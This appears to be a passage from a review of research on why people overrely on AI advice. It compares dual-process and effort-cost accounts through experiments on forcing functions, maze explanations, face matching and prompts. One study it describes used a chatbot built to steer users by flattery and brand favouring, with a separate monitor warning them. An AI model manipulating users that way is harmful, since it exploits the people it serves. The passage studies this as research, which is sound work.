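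In the numerical example of Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker, who therefore loses 0.10 × 14, or 1.4 units, on average by delegating a task. A worker who is too bad at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile will delegate any task that takes more than 1.4 units of effort, even though the AI is worse at it. If the task takes 2.5 units of effort, the worker gains 1.1 units by delegating. The employer has 26 units at stake and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort, so when the worker delegates, the employer loses 2.6 units on average, saves 0.75, and is worse off by 1.85.

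A better AI can lower the chance that a task is done correctly. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, such a worker will delegate any task that takes more than 0.7 units of effort. The worker used to do one-unit tasks by hand, with a 75% chance of success, but now delegates them, and the chance falls to 70%. The switch is sudden because the worker's gain is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so it is best to delegate either all tasks of a given kind or none. The guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for two possible states doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that people can add a little information to the AI's advice with correspondingly small effort. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker has to do the whole task or leave it to the AI.

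Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a clinician who read the same 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI. The clinician's findings fully matched those of experts in 44.7% of cases without the AI and 39.5% with it. The AI's own findings fully matched in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time on each case. The drop in accuracy amounts to two cases and could easily be chance, although the results look like the clinician gave up accuracy to save effort. Huang and colleagues offer the exercise only to show how real data would fit into the model.

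People with accurate beliefs will still overrely to some extent. Biswas gives the example of an AI whose answers are right 80% of the time, partly right 10% of the time and wrong 10% of the time. If the best policy is to accept them all unchecked, a person who does so has chosen correctly but still has an overreliance score of 0.15, with each partly right answer counted as half an error. Biswas therefore prefers to measure regret, which is how much worse a person does than they would with the best policy. On hard tasks in the simulation, overreliance was higher with a poor AI than with a good one (0.28 versus 0.12), but regret was lower (0.17 versus 0.44).

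### Can hidden costs explain anything?

Critics can object that the effort-cost explanation fits any result, because nobody can observe how much a person minds effort. A defender can say that people who accepted wrong advice minded the effort of checking too much, and that people who checked minded it little. A defender can also adjust the assumed value of a right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid most participants a flat $4 for 20 minutes, with no bonus for right answers, so checking earned those participants no extra money. To explain why any of them checked, a defender has to add some other benefit, such as pride in doing well or the wish to protect the good record on the recruitment website that the study required.

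The objection is right about single results but is weaker against comparisons. If researchers randomly assign people to an easy or a hard explanation, differences in how much people mind effort will roughly cancel out between the groups. The five predictions are all comparisons of this kind, and any of them could fail. They remain open to doubt only where changing the effort of checking also changes something else. For instance, a highlighted path that stops at a wall makes an error take less effort to find, but also makes it more eye-catching.

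The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed in 2015 that some patterns of behaviour cannot be explained by any cost of effort. Suppose someone gets 90% of questions right when a right answer earns 10 cents, but only 70% of the same kind of question right when it earns a dollar. At 10 cents, the extra accuracy earned an average of 2 cents per question, so the extra effort must have cost the person no more than 2 cents. At a dollar, the person gave up an average of 20 cents per question to avoid the same effort, so it must have cost at least 20 cents, which contradicts the first result. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Nathaniel Neligh found that people adjusted their attention to rewards roughly as the general theory requires, but not in the way that costs based on Shannon entropy imply. The exact thresholds in models that use those costs, including the 88% above,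 are therefore less reliable than the general idea.

Researchers can also measure the cost of effort separately. In a method called cognitive effort discounting, people choose between a hard task for more money and an easy one for less, and the researcher adjusts the amounts until the person has no preference. If someone has no preference between $2.00 for the hard task and $1.40 for the easy one, the extra effort costs them the equivalent of 60 cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted this method in their fifth experiment to measure how much explanations are worth to people in money.

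A stricter test would use a measure of how much each person minds effort to predict, before they saw any advice, how high the stakes would have to be for them to start checking. Researchers would also have to ask people how accurate they think the AI is. Otherwise, they could explain away a failed prediction by guessing at people's beliefs about the AI, just as they could by guessing at how much people mind effort. The effort-cost explanation would then be wrong about anyone who didn't much mind effort, knew that the AI often erred, had good reason to want the right answer, and still accepted wrong advice that they could have checked in a few seconds.

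## Where the two explanations predict different results

Under both explanations, careful thinking takes effort and people avoid it. Under the dual-process explanation, a person who accepts a wrong answer never started to check it, while under the effort-cost explanation, checking was not worth the effort. This difference is hard to test because supporters of each explanation can reinterpret the other side's evidence to fit their own.

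The two explanations differ on how cognitive forcing functions work. Buçinca and colleagues made people wait for the AI's advice, answer before seeing it, or click to ask for it, and intended each step to interrupt quick judgment. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that such steps raise the cost of relying on the AI. Someone who must wait 30 seconds for advice may find it quicker to answer alone, and someone who has already worked out an answer saves no effort by copying the AI's. Elsewhere in their paper, they suggest that forcing functions make the task itself harder. This fits their framework less well, because the framework predicts that people rely more on unexplained advice as tasks get harder.

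Dual-process theorists can also account for the effect of explanations that make errors easy to see. Suppose an AI highlights a route through a maze that passes through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues would say that the highlighting made the answer easy to check, while a dual-process theorist would say that seeing the wall made the person doubt the answer and start to think.

### One account at two levels

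Both explanations could be right. People may have a fast and a slow way of thinking, and weigh costs and benefits to decide when to start the slow one.

*A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* asks why people would have two systems rather than some other number. It argues that more systems make thinking more flexible, but choosing between them takes time and effort, so two may be a sensible compromise. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) derives a two-system model from an optimization problem. In that model, System 1 favors options that are familiar or stand out, because they carry a lower cost in the optimization. An AI's answer displayed on a screen stands out more than most other options, so on this view System 1 would readily settle on it.

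Weighing whether to analyze a suggestion cannot itself require careful thought, so De Neys argues that the switch to analysis must be intuitive. In his model, people start analyzing when their uncertainty, U, reaches a threshold, and he suggests that the cost of neglecting other tasks might lower U. If the threshold is 0.7 and a suggestion leaves someone with a U of 0.75, the person stops to think. If an urgent email then lowers U by 0.1, to 0.65, the same person accepts the suggestion. De Neys leaves open whether one mechanism governs both when people question a first hunch and when they stop a long calculation.

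A choice can be strategic without being conscious, and it may involve no calculation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) cites research suggesting that people learn from experience when to think, at least sometimes by repeating what has worked before. Someone who has checked 50 answers and found them all right will tend to stop checking. People also shift to more accurate and more effortful strategies when more is at stake. Bolenz, Profitt and colleagues (2022) call this metacontrol in *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*.

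If the two explanations fit together in this way, the remaining dispute is about how closely people adjust their checking to the effort and benefit of checking each suggestion. Someone who weighs each suggestion will start checking as soon as a check becomes easy or important, while someone who relies on habit or a general impression of the AI's competence will carry on as before until experience changes that habit or impression.

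### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation, in its pure form, predicts will happen to overreliance. The last row covers what people know about their own checking.

| Change | Dual-process explanation | Effort-cost explanation | Do they diverge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay for accuracy | Little change, because people who feel no doubt see nothing to check; a fall if pay makes them more inclined to think | Falls, because catching an error is worth more | Partly |
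| Harder tasks, with unexplained advice | Rises, because the right answer is less likely to come to mind and compete with the AI's | Rises, because checking takes more work | No |
| Cheaper checking, no prompt to think | No change, because people do not start to check | Falls, because more checks are worth making | **Yes** |
| A prompt to think, no cheaper checking | Falls, because the prompt starts analysis | No change, because a check costs and gains as much as before | **Yes** |
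| A forced delay | Falls, because people cannot act on their first response | Falls, because the time is lost anyway and thinking costs less | No |
| A time limit | Rises, because analysis is slow | Rises, because time is scarcer | No |
| Awareness of not having checked | Low, because no doubt arose | High if the weighing is conscious; otherwise no clear prediction | Partly |

To test the effect of easier checking, researchers have to reduce the effort it takes without also prompting people to think. Suppose an AI answers questions about a long document, and a button opens the passage that the answer came from. The button looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it gives no hint of an error. Participants practise with it beforehand so that they know how little effort it takes. The effort-cost explanation predicts that they will open the passage often, for right and wrong answers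 alike. The dual-process explanation predicts that they will rarely open it. A highlighted route that runs through a wall is a weaker test, because the error itself is easy to notice.

In a fair test of prompts, the prompt must not also reduce the work of checking. A short reminder to think carefully meets this condition, and it takes only a second to read. If it reduces overreliance, that is evidence against the effort-cost explanation, unless people took the reminder as a hint that the AI often errs or that somebody would judge their answers. Asking people to answer before they see the advice is a weaker test, because by then they have already done most of the work of checking it.

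Both explanations can account for higher pay reducing overreliance, since dual-process theorists also expect people to think more when they care more about a problem. But the effort-cost explanation also predicts when pay should matter. By the checking rule, if the AI is right 80% of the time and a check corrects 90% of errors, raising the reward from 10 cents to 50 cents raises the value of a check from 1.8 cents to 9 cents. This should change people's behaviour when checking takes effort equivalent to 5 cents, but not when it takes effort equivalent to 1 cent or 20. If higher pay only made people more careful in general, there would be no reason to expect that pattern.

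Finding that pay has no effect would not refute the effort-cost explanation. *Deriving Mental Energy From Task Completion* describes theories in which people put in the least effort a task needs, rather than the most the reward would justify. Under these theories, people who think they are already doing enough would not try harder for more money.

The dual-process explanation makes no firm prediction about harder tasks that would distinguish it from the checking-cost explanation. Evans and Stanovich expect difficult problems to make people analyse, but the AI's answer may prevent a problem from feeling difficult.

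Both explanations predict that a forced delay should help. If unchecked intuition is the problem, a delay gives people time to deliberate, and *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* (Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues, 2020) proposes that deliberation at least makes people less likely to give the response that is immediately available. De Neys also considers the possibility that a first intuition simply fades if a person doesn't act on it. If the cost of checking is the problem, a delay helps because a person made to wait has nothing better to do than think. *Pause before action* models this with computer simulations in which the benefit of thinking levels off while its cost keeps rising. The net benefit therefore peaks and then declines, so a short wait could be better than a long one. Letting people do other paid work during the delay would not separate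 the two explanations, because both predict that the delay would then help less. Thinking would take time away from the paid work, and the work would distract people from analysing.

Time limits also don't separate the two explanations. In a version of the model by Huang and colleagues, workers have a fixed amount of time or attention. When that amount is small, workers who are bad at spotting errors delegate tasks to the AI unchecked, even if they would otherwise have avoided using it, because they can no longer do the work by hand. Dual-process theory predicts the same behaviour from people who have no time to analyse.

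Asking people whether they checked is informative only if they know whether they did. Measuring their confidence may be more informative. Someone who believes the AI is right 80% of the time and skips a check to save effort should be about 80% sure of the answer. Someone who never felt any doubt should be more confident. Researchers could also offer to replace the answer with the correct one for a small fee. If a right answer earns 50 cents, someone who is 80% sure should pay up to 10 cents, while someone who feels certain should pay nothing. These predictions also depend on people being at least partly aware of their doubts.

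### What designers should do under each explanation

If people accept advice because nothing makes them stop, designers should interrupt them. But interruptions take time, and most of that time is spent on answers that were right. A 10-second interruption before every answer adds up to 50 seconds for each wrong answer if the AI is right 80% of the time, and 200 seconds if it is right 95% of the time. People may also refuse to use a system that keeps stopping them. Buçinca and colleagues therefore propose adaptive systems that interrupt people only in the small share of cases where this is likely to improve the decision. The timing of interruptions would depend on how uncertain the AI is and how much the user enjoys effortful thinking.

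If people skip checks because checking takes too much effort, designers should make errors easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues recommend easy explanations for hard tasks, where they save the most work. They also suggest making tasks more enjoyable, so that people want to engage with them. Even a good explanation may take too long to read when time is short. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to read explanations for individual patients. Since they could not check each answer, these clinicians asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated, which would give them a sound basis for trusting it in general.

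The effort-cost explanation also recommends raising the reward for being right. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out how much this should help when a person can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone. A rational person accepts when

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(person) − λ/(γ + β)

where *P*(AI) and *P*(person) are the chances that each is right, λ is the cost of solving the problem, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the reward is 4 cents, the penalty is 2 cents and the effort costs the equivalent of 0.6 cents. The last term is then 0.6/6, or 10 percentage points. A person who would be right 80% of the time will accept the answers of an AI that is right only 75% of the time. If the reward and the penalty are both four times as large, the term shrinks to 2.5 points and the person will solve the problem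 alone.

Higher stakes never completely remove the effort term. Holstein and colleagues therefore propose a bonus for people who solve a problem themselves and get it right. A bonus of λ/*P*(person), or 0.75 cents in the example, exactly offsets the effort. But it pays people for working alone rather than for checking the AI's advice. If the bonus is any larger, a rational person will sometimes reject the advice of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

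A designer who picks the wrong explanation may waste effort on a fix that doesn't help. Making checking easier won't help people who never think of doing it, and people who find checking too much work may still accept the answer after an interruption.

### Two other causes of overreliance

People may also skip checks because they think the AI is more accurate than it is. To an observer, their behavior looks the same as acting on intuition or avoiding effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts overestimating an AI's abilities among the main risks of treating it as humanlike. It describes a study in which people who attributed knowledge or intelligence to an AI also relied on it more, though the study did not establish causation.

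Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting their results by always calling their system "the AI", describing its answers as suggestions that participants could reject, and giving no feedback on answers during the main task. These steps cannot prevent an explanation from changing what people believe about the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no useful content raised trust in a recommender system almost as much as real ones. An explanation can therefore affect overreliance through people's beliefs as well as through the cost of checking.

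People can also misjudge the time and effort involved. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that participants expected an AI's help to shorten a task from about 97 seconds to 41, and that they overestimated how much time and mental effort it would save.

People can also accept wrong advice because they are unable to find the error, even when they suspect the answer and examine it carefully. *Deliberate reasoning is not affected by language* describes Keith Stanovich's distinction between the capacity to reason deliberately and the ability to know when and how to do it. A prompt can help people know when to reason, but neither a prompt nor higher pay can supply knowledge they lack.

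People who are unable to find errors can also appear unwilling to look for them. If they know they are unlikely to find an error, they have little to gain from checking and may sensibly not try. An explanation that makes errors obvious may reduce overreliance because people can now find the errors, even if checking takes just as long as before. Researchers who see only the fall in overreliance could wrongly conclude that it happened because checking took less time.

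### Telling the four causes apart

Researchers cannot distinguish these causes by the overreliance rate alone, because all four can produce the same rate. They also need to know what people believe about the AI, whether people check its advice, and whether those who check can find the error. The table gives the simplest pattern for each cause, assuming it acts alone.

| Cause | Belief about the AI's accuracy | Checks the answer? | Finds the error when required to check? | What should reduce overreliance |
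|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked intuition | About right | No | Usually | A prompt alone |
| Cost of checking | About right | No | Usually | Cheaper checks or higher stakes |
| Mistaken belief | Too high | No | Usually | Accurate information about the AI's record |
| Inability | About right | Yes | Rarely | Training, or help that reveals the error |

Researchers can measure ability by having one group answer the same questions without AI and requiring another to check every answer. They can record whether people open a source or trace a route, which is better evidence of checking than response time. To measure the cost of a check, they can time it and use cognitive effort discounting.

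Researchers also have to measure how often people accept right advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts each decision by whether the person followed or overrode the AI and whether the AI was right. Suppose an interruption lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 60%. If acceptance of right answers stays near 80%, this suggests that people are checking successfully. If it falls equally, they have only become more reluctant to follow the AI.

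Some of these measurements can change the behaviour they are meant to record. Asking people to estimate the AI's accuracy before every question may prompt them to doubt it. Researchers can avoid this by asking about accuracy only at the end, or by asking a separate group that has seen the same advice.

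## Experiments that interrupt quick acceptance of AI advice

When Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions in 2021, they knew of no earlier intervention designed and shown to reduce overreliance on AI. They chose a task that needs no expertise. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace one ingredient to lower the carbohydrate content while keeping the flavour similar. They chose the ingredient to remove and its replacement from separate lists of about ten. Random guessing would identify the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

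The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. Its advice was correct for 75% of the meals. For the other meals, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which on these plates was a low-carbohydrate food. For example, if a plate held rice, chicken and carrots and the AI missed the rice, it would suggest replacing the carrots. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, along with four possible replacements and figures for each, so a participant could catch the error by noticing that the rice was on the plate but not on the list.

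Some participants worked without AI. In two explanation designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. In three forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the advice, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. Buçinca and colleagues expected people who asked for an explanation to read it, and people whose answer the AI contradicted to wonder why. They expected people in the third design to use the wait to form their own idea, then test the explanation against it.

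Each participant answered 26 questions in two blocks, with a different design in each block. The AI was wrong on three questions per block. The results cover 199 online workers. The researchers excluded another 49 who kept removing ingredients that were not on the plate, and 12 who saw only designs that the paper does not report.

### What forcing changed

The table gives the results for the questions the AI got wrong.

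| Participant's choice | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Copied both of the AI's choices | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48% when participants chose what to remove. Other mistakes stayed about as common, so nearly all of the avoided errors became right answers. Lack of ability alone is therefore unlikely to explain why participants followed the AI's wrong advice. But participants who were given forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

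For the full two-part decision, the fall from 30% to 26% could easily be due to chance. This measure is less sensitive because a participant who removed the AI's wrong ingredient but chose a different replacement counted as making an independent mistake. However, the share who got both choices right rose significantly, from 3% to 9%.

Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing would improve performance over all questions, and it did not. Participants removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with explanations alone, compared with 42% without AI. Since forcing helped on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong, it must have hurt on the others. If *r* is accuracy on the questions the AI got right, then with explanations alone

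0.75*r* + 0.25 × 8% = 56%

which gives *r* = 72%. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives 67%. So forcing lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by about 5.

If forced participants had merely ignored the AI more often, they would have had to ignore it nearly half the time to raise their accuracy from 8% to 27% on the questions it got wrong. Their accuracy on the questions it got right would then have dropped to roughly 57%, because participants without AI answered only about 40% of those correctly. These are estimates from rounded averages, but the actual figure was 67%, which suggests that forced participants compared the advice with their own judgment.

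### How forcing changes costs

The fact that participants started comparing does not show why they hadn't done so before. They had very little financial reason to compare. Everyone received $2.50, and the best performer in each of three batches received another $3. The bonuses averaged about 3.5 cents for each of the 260 people recruited, or 12 seconds' pay at the study's hourly rate. Someone who didn't expect to come first had no extra money to gain by checking. The effort-cost explanation therefore predicts heavy overreliance in the explanation designs, even though comparing a list with a photograph takes only a few seconds.

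The forcing designs left pay unchanged, but two of them changed how much time or effort participants could save by accepting the AI's advice. Participants who had to wait 30 seconds could use that time to think without taking any longer, and those who had to answer first had already done the work that copying the AI would have saved. Both explanations therefore predict that these two designs reduce overreliance. The 30-second wait was also long for this study, in which participants took 15 minutes on average, or less than 35 seconds per question.

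The request button is the most useful of the three designs for separating the two explanations, because a click takes only about a second. Clicking and copying is still far less work than studying the meal, so the effort-cost explanation predicts that people will click nearly every time and copy the advice as before. A large drop in overreliance from the button alone would favour the dual-process explanation. However, the paper's averages combine all three forcing designs, so they don't show the button's separate effect. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs, but with only about 130 decisions on wrong advice per design, they could have detected only a large difference.

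Participants' ratings don't support the suggestion by Vasconcelos and colleagues that forcing may have worked by making the task harder. On a five-point scale, participants rated the task's difficulty at 2.84 on average with the forcing designs and 2.86 with the explanation designs. The scale could detect a difference, since the average without AI was 3.66. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex to use (2.95 against 2.64), but that rating reflects the difficulty of the system more than that of the task.

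The ratings don't weaken the other cost arguments, because people can think during an unavoidable wait without spending extra time or finding the task harder. They do count slightly against the dual-process explanation. If forcing made people analyse meals they would otherwise have skimmed, they might be expected to notice the extra work. However, they gave one rating after 13 questions, and may have based it mainly on how much help they eventually got.

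### Advice on request

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the request button by itself. Its 80 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was correct on 92.5% of the pairs, but participants knew only that it could be wrong. For half of the 160 pairs, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs. For the other half, participants could press a key to see it.

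They pressed the key on 27% of pairs. This does not fit well with the idea that people take any answer they can get with little effort, although judging two faces is also quick and the top 10% of performers earned a bonus. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. Participants did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right and slightly better on pairs it got wrong, but the improvement was too small to be sure of.

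People who asked for the advice followed it more often than people who saw it automatically. When the AI was wrong, participants did best on the pairs where they had not looked at its answer. Any protection from the button seems to have come from keeping wrong advice out of sight, and there is no sign that asking for advice made people examine it more critically. The comparison is confounded because participants chose when to ask, probably when they were undecided. They also had no explanation to examine, unlike participants in the meal experiment.

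In a second experiment, with 77 people, the AI's answer was always visible and the key revealed a score for how similar the two faces were. Participants asked for the score on 12% of pairs when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they had some sense of which answers to doubt before they saw the score. After seeing it, they followed the AI less, and they became less accurate when the AI was right but not reliably more accurate when it was wrong. The score could not have helped much as a check, because the AI's answer was derived from it by counting any pair that scored above 60% as a match.

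### Advice after a first answer

In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, the 86 participants first judged each pair without the AI. They saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and then made a final decision. They switched in 44% of these disagreements.

Based on the published percentages, participants gave up their first answer in about 59% of the cases where the AI was right and about 16% of the cases where it was wrong. Someone following a rule of thumb about the AI's general competence would have switched equally often in both. Participants evidently had some way to tell good corrections from bad ones, whether they looked at the faces again or kept the answers they had felt sure about.

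Even so, the procedure increased errors on the pairs the AI got wrong. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI on 38% of those pairs when they answered first, compared with 28% when its answer appeared immediately. The 38% was made up of 26% where participants had made the same mistake alone, so no advice appeared, and 12% where they had been right and switched to the AI's answer.

Kokje and colleagues attribute the worse result to the mistakes that matched the AI's, which nothing challenged. This can't fully explain the result, because wrong advice shown immediately doesn't challenge those mistakes either. With immediate advice, participants did barely worse on these pairs than in their own first answers (28% against 26%), so there was very little overreliance to remove. In the answer-first version, the advice appeared only when it disagreed with a participant's answer. It was right in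 nearly two thirds of those cases, so participants who took its appearance as a sign that they had made a mistake were usually correct.

Accuracy over all pairs was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's own and not significantly different from accuracy with immediate advice. The contrast with the meal experiment fits fairly well with the explanation that people accept advice to save effort. Working out which food has the most carbohydrate takes some thought, which people can avoid by copying the AI, but not if they have to answer first. Comparing two faces takes only a moment, so copying saves little effort. A dual-process theorist could reply that people recognise faces largely by intuition, so analysis has less to add.

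### Prompts that follow the advice

A prompt shown after the advice tests interruption better than a delay or a hidden answer does, because the person only has to answer the prompt before accepting the advice.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on AI writing assistants that plan before drafting. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a flawed step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft. Participants judged how ready the work was, answered a prompt, and judged it again. They also wrote feedback and could earn a bonus if it was good.

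One group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in proposing it. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, and it did not increase the mental effort participants reported. Answering both questions may have been no better or even worse. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful.

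The content of the question clearly made a difference. If only the interruption mattered, the two questions should have worked about equally well, and answering both should have worked at least as well as answering one. A dual-process theorist can say that people needed to start the right kind of analysis, and that a second question tired them. But the assumptions prompt may also have made checking easier. Participants could pick from a list of possible assumptions, and recognizing a doubtful one on a list is less work than finding it in a plan and a 500-word draft. Imagining what would follow if a step failed doesn't reveal whether the step was right. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to drop the list and have people think of the assumptions themselves.

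*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about chatbot steering, with and without a required written reply. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them at set points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program watched the conversation and could warn them when it detected steering. Without intervention, participants accepted 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings that required no response cut this to 53.7%. When participants had to reply to the warning in writing, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others.

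A warning of this kind interrupts people and also tells them which message to doubt, so they have less work to do to find the problem. The written reply is closer to pure forcing, and it brought no detectable benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that composing a reply may have taken attention participants needed to examine the chatbot's message, though they did not measure attention. With 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Participants also faced no real consequences, since nobody had to stay in the hotel they picked.

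The warnings worked without making people noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who received warnings did not report significantly more awareness afterwards. If the warnings had prompted careful analysis, participants would probably have recognized more of the manipulation. Perhaps the warnings only made people warier of the chatbot. The compliance figures cover only steered recommendations, so they can't show whether people also rejected good suggestions more often.

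In an experiment with 373 participants, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This does not necessarily mean that participants were already thinking carefully, because a biased recommendation may contain no visible error in any one case, and then neither a prompt nor an easier check would expose it.

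### Withholding part of the explanation

Another form of forcing, giving readers only a partial explanation of the AI's answer, tests the two accounts against each other more directly. Readers have to fill the gap themselves, which should make them think but also makes the answer more work to check. If the dual-process account is right, a partial explanation could reduce overreliance more than a full one, whereas the effort-cost account predicts that it would reduce it less.

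In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and three colleagues tested partial explanations on two tasks: finding the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths (264 people) and correcting spelling and grammar in short texts (210 people). Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that they were less effective than showing the complete solution.

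Forcing does not easily explain the advantage of full over partial explanations, since the full version left participants less to work out. The effort-cost explanation predicts this advantage. A dual-process theorist can reply, as with the highlighted maze route, that a complete solution makes some mistakes obvious enough to raise doubt on their own. Still, the result counts against the assumption that people overrely less the more an interface makes them think.

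## Experiments that change the difficulty of the task and of checking

De Jong's complete solutions may have worked better than the partial ones because they made it easier for participants to find a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested that idea directly. In five experiments with 731 people, they changed how hard a task was to do alone, how hard the AI's answer was to check and, in one experiment, how much participants were paid for a right answer.

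### The maze task

Participants saw a maze with a marked start and four exits, and had to work out which exit was the true one. Small mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and large ones 50 by 50. Six online workers first tried the mazes without help. The researchers dropped every small maze that any of the six got wrong, and every medium or large maze that all six got right.

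A simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation. In the basic version, the explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it would find the error.

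Participants practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. The AI got about a fifth of the practice mazes wrong, so participants had some idea of how often it erred. Overreliance is therefore less likely to result from a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy here than in many other experiments. In the main part of the experiment, participants got no feedback.

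### Larger mazes

The first experiment had 340 participants. Half did 30 small and medium mazes, six of them with a wrong suggestion. The other half did large mazes, which took longer, so they did half as many. Within each half, 85 people saw the highlighted path and 85 did not.

The 2023 paper reports its results on an unexplained scale. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) state in the appendix to *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, an earlier workshop version of the experiment, that they used a logistic model, so the results are differences in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A difference of 1.74 in log-odds means the odds are *e*^1.74, or 5.7, times as high.

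The table compares people who saw only the suggestion with people who also saw the path. The percentages follow from coefficients in the workshop version. They describe a typical participant on a typical maze, so they will differ somewhat from simple averages. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

| Maze | Overreliance, suggestion only | Overreliance with path | Difference in log-odds | Ratio of odds |
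|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| Medium | 20% | 9% | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Large | 67% | 27% | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |

The path clearly reduced overreliance on the large mazes, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. They had also predicted a reduction on the medium mazes, but the results did not support this. The estimate was in the predicted direction, but the interval was wide enough to include no effect.

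On the small mazes, almost nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, whether or not it came with a path. Vasconcelos and colleagues count this as support for their view that explanations make no difference when a task is easy. The support is weak, because even an excellent explanation could barely have lowered a rate of 0.3%.

The experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems that explanations help more on harder tasks. The path reduced overreliance by 40 percentage points on the large mazes and by only about 10 on the medium ones. But overreliance without the path was much higher on the large mazes, and the relative reductions were closer, at about 60% on the large mazes and about half on the medium ones. The two log-odds estimates differ by 0.8, and judging by the width of their intervals, the true difference could lie anywhere between about −0.7 and 2.3, so the path may have helped about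 equally at both sizes.

Maze size itself had a much clearer effect. Without a path, overreliance rose steeply from the small to the medium mazes, by 3.97 in log-odds (2.53 to 5.48). Huang and colleagues cite experiments and studies of real work in which people also relied more on AI when tasks were harder and less predictable, even where the AI was less accurate. But both explanations of overreliance predict this pattern.

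### Clearer and less clear explanations

In the second experiment, another 170 people received the AI's path as one word per step, such as "left, up, right". To check it, they had to trace it onto the maze themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared them with the people who had seen highlighted paths in the first experiment.

On both medium and large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with written paths as with highlighted ones. The difference in log-odds was 1.63 for both sizes (0.56 to 2.78 for medium, 0.69 to 2.57 for large). The two groups came from separate rounds of recruitment, so people were not randomly assigned to an explanation, but that alone is unlikely to account for a difference this large.

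Overreliance was about the same with written paths as with no explanation. This fits poorly with the suggestion by Buçinca and colleagues that the mere presence of an explanation can increase overreliance, because a long list of directions that hardly anyone would want to check should have shown that effect clearly.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to make errors on the large mazes as obvious as possible. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, it continued beyond the wall in blue. The researchers compared both groups with participants from the first two experiments.

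None of the 15 people who saw the blue path accepted a wrong suggestion, and Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance can fall to zero. But each person saw only three wrong suggestions, for a total of 45 decisions. Even if 18% of all people would accept at least one of the three, a sample of 15 would still include none of them about one time in 20. The published estimate of the effect, 41.7 in log-odds (5.1 to 153.8), is so large only because a rate of zero has no finite log-odds.

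The path that stopped at the wall also did better than no explanation, by 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36). Its advantage over the ordinary highlighted path, 1.48 (−0.49 to 3.60), could be due to chance.

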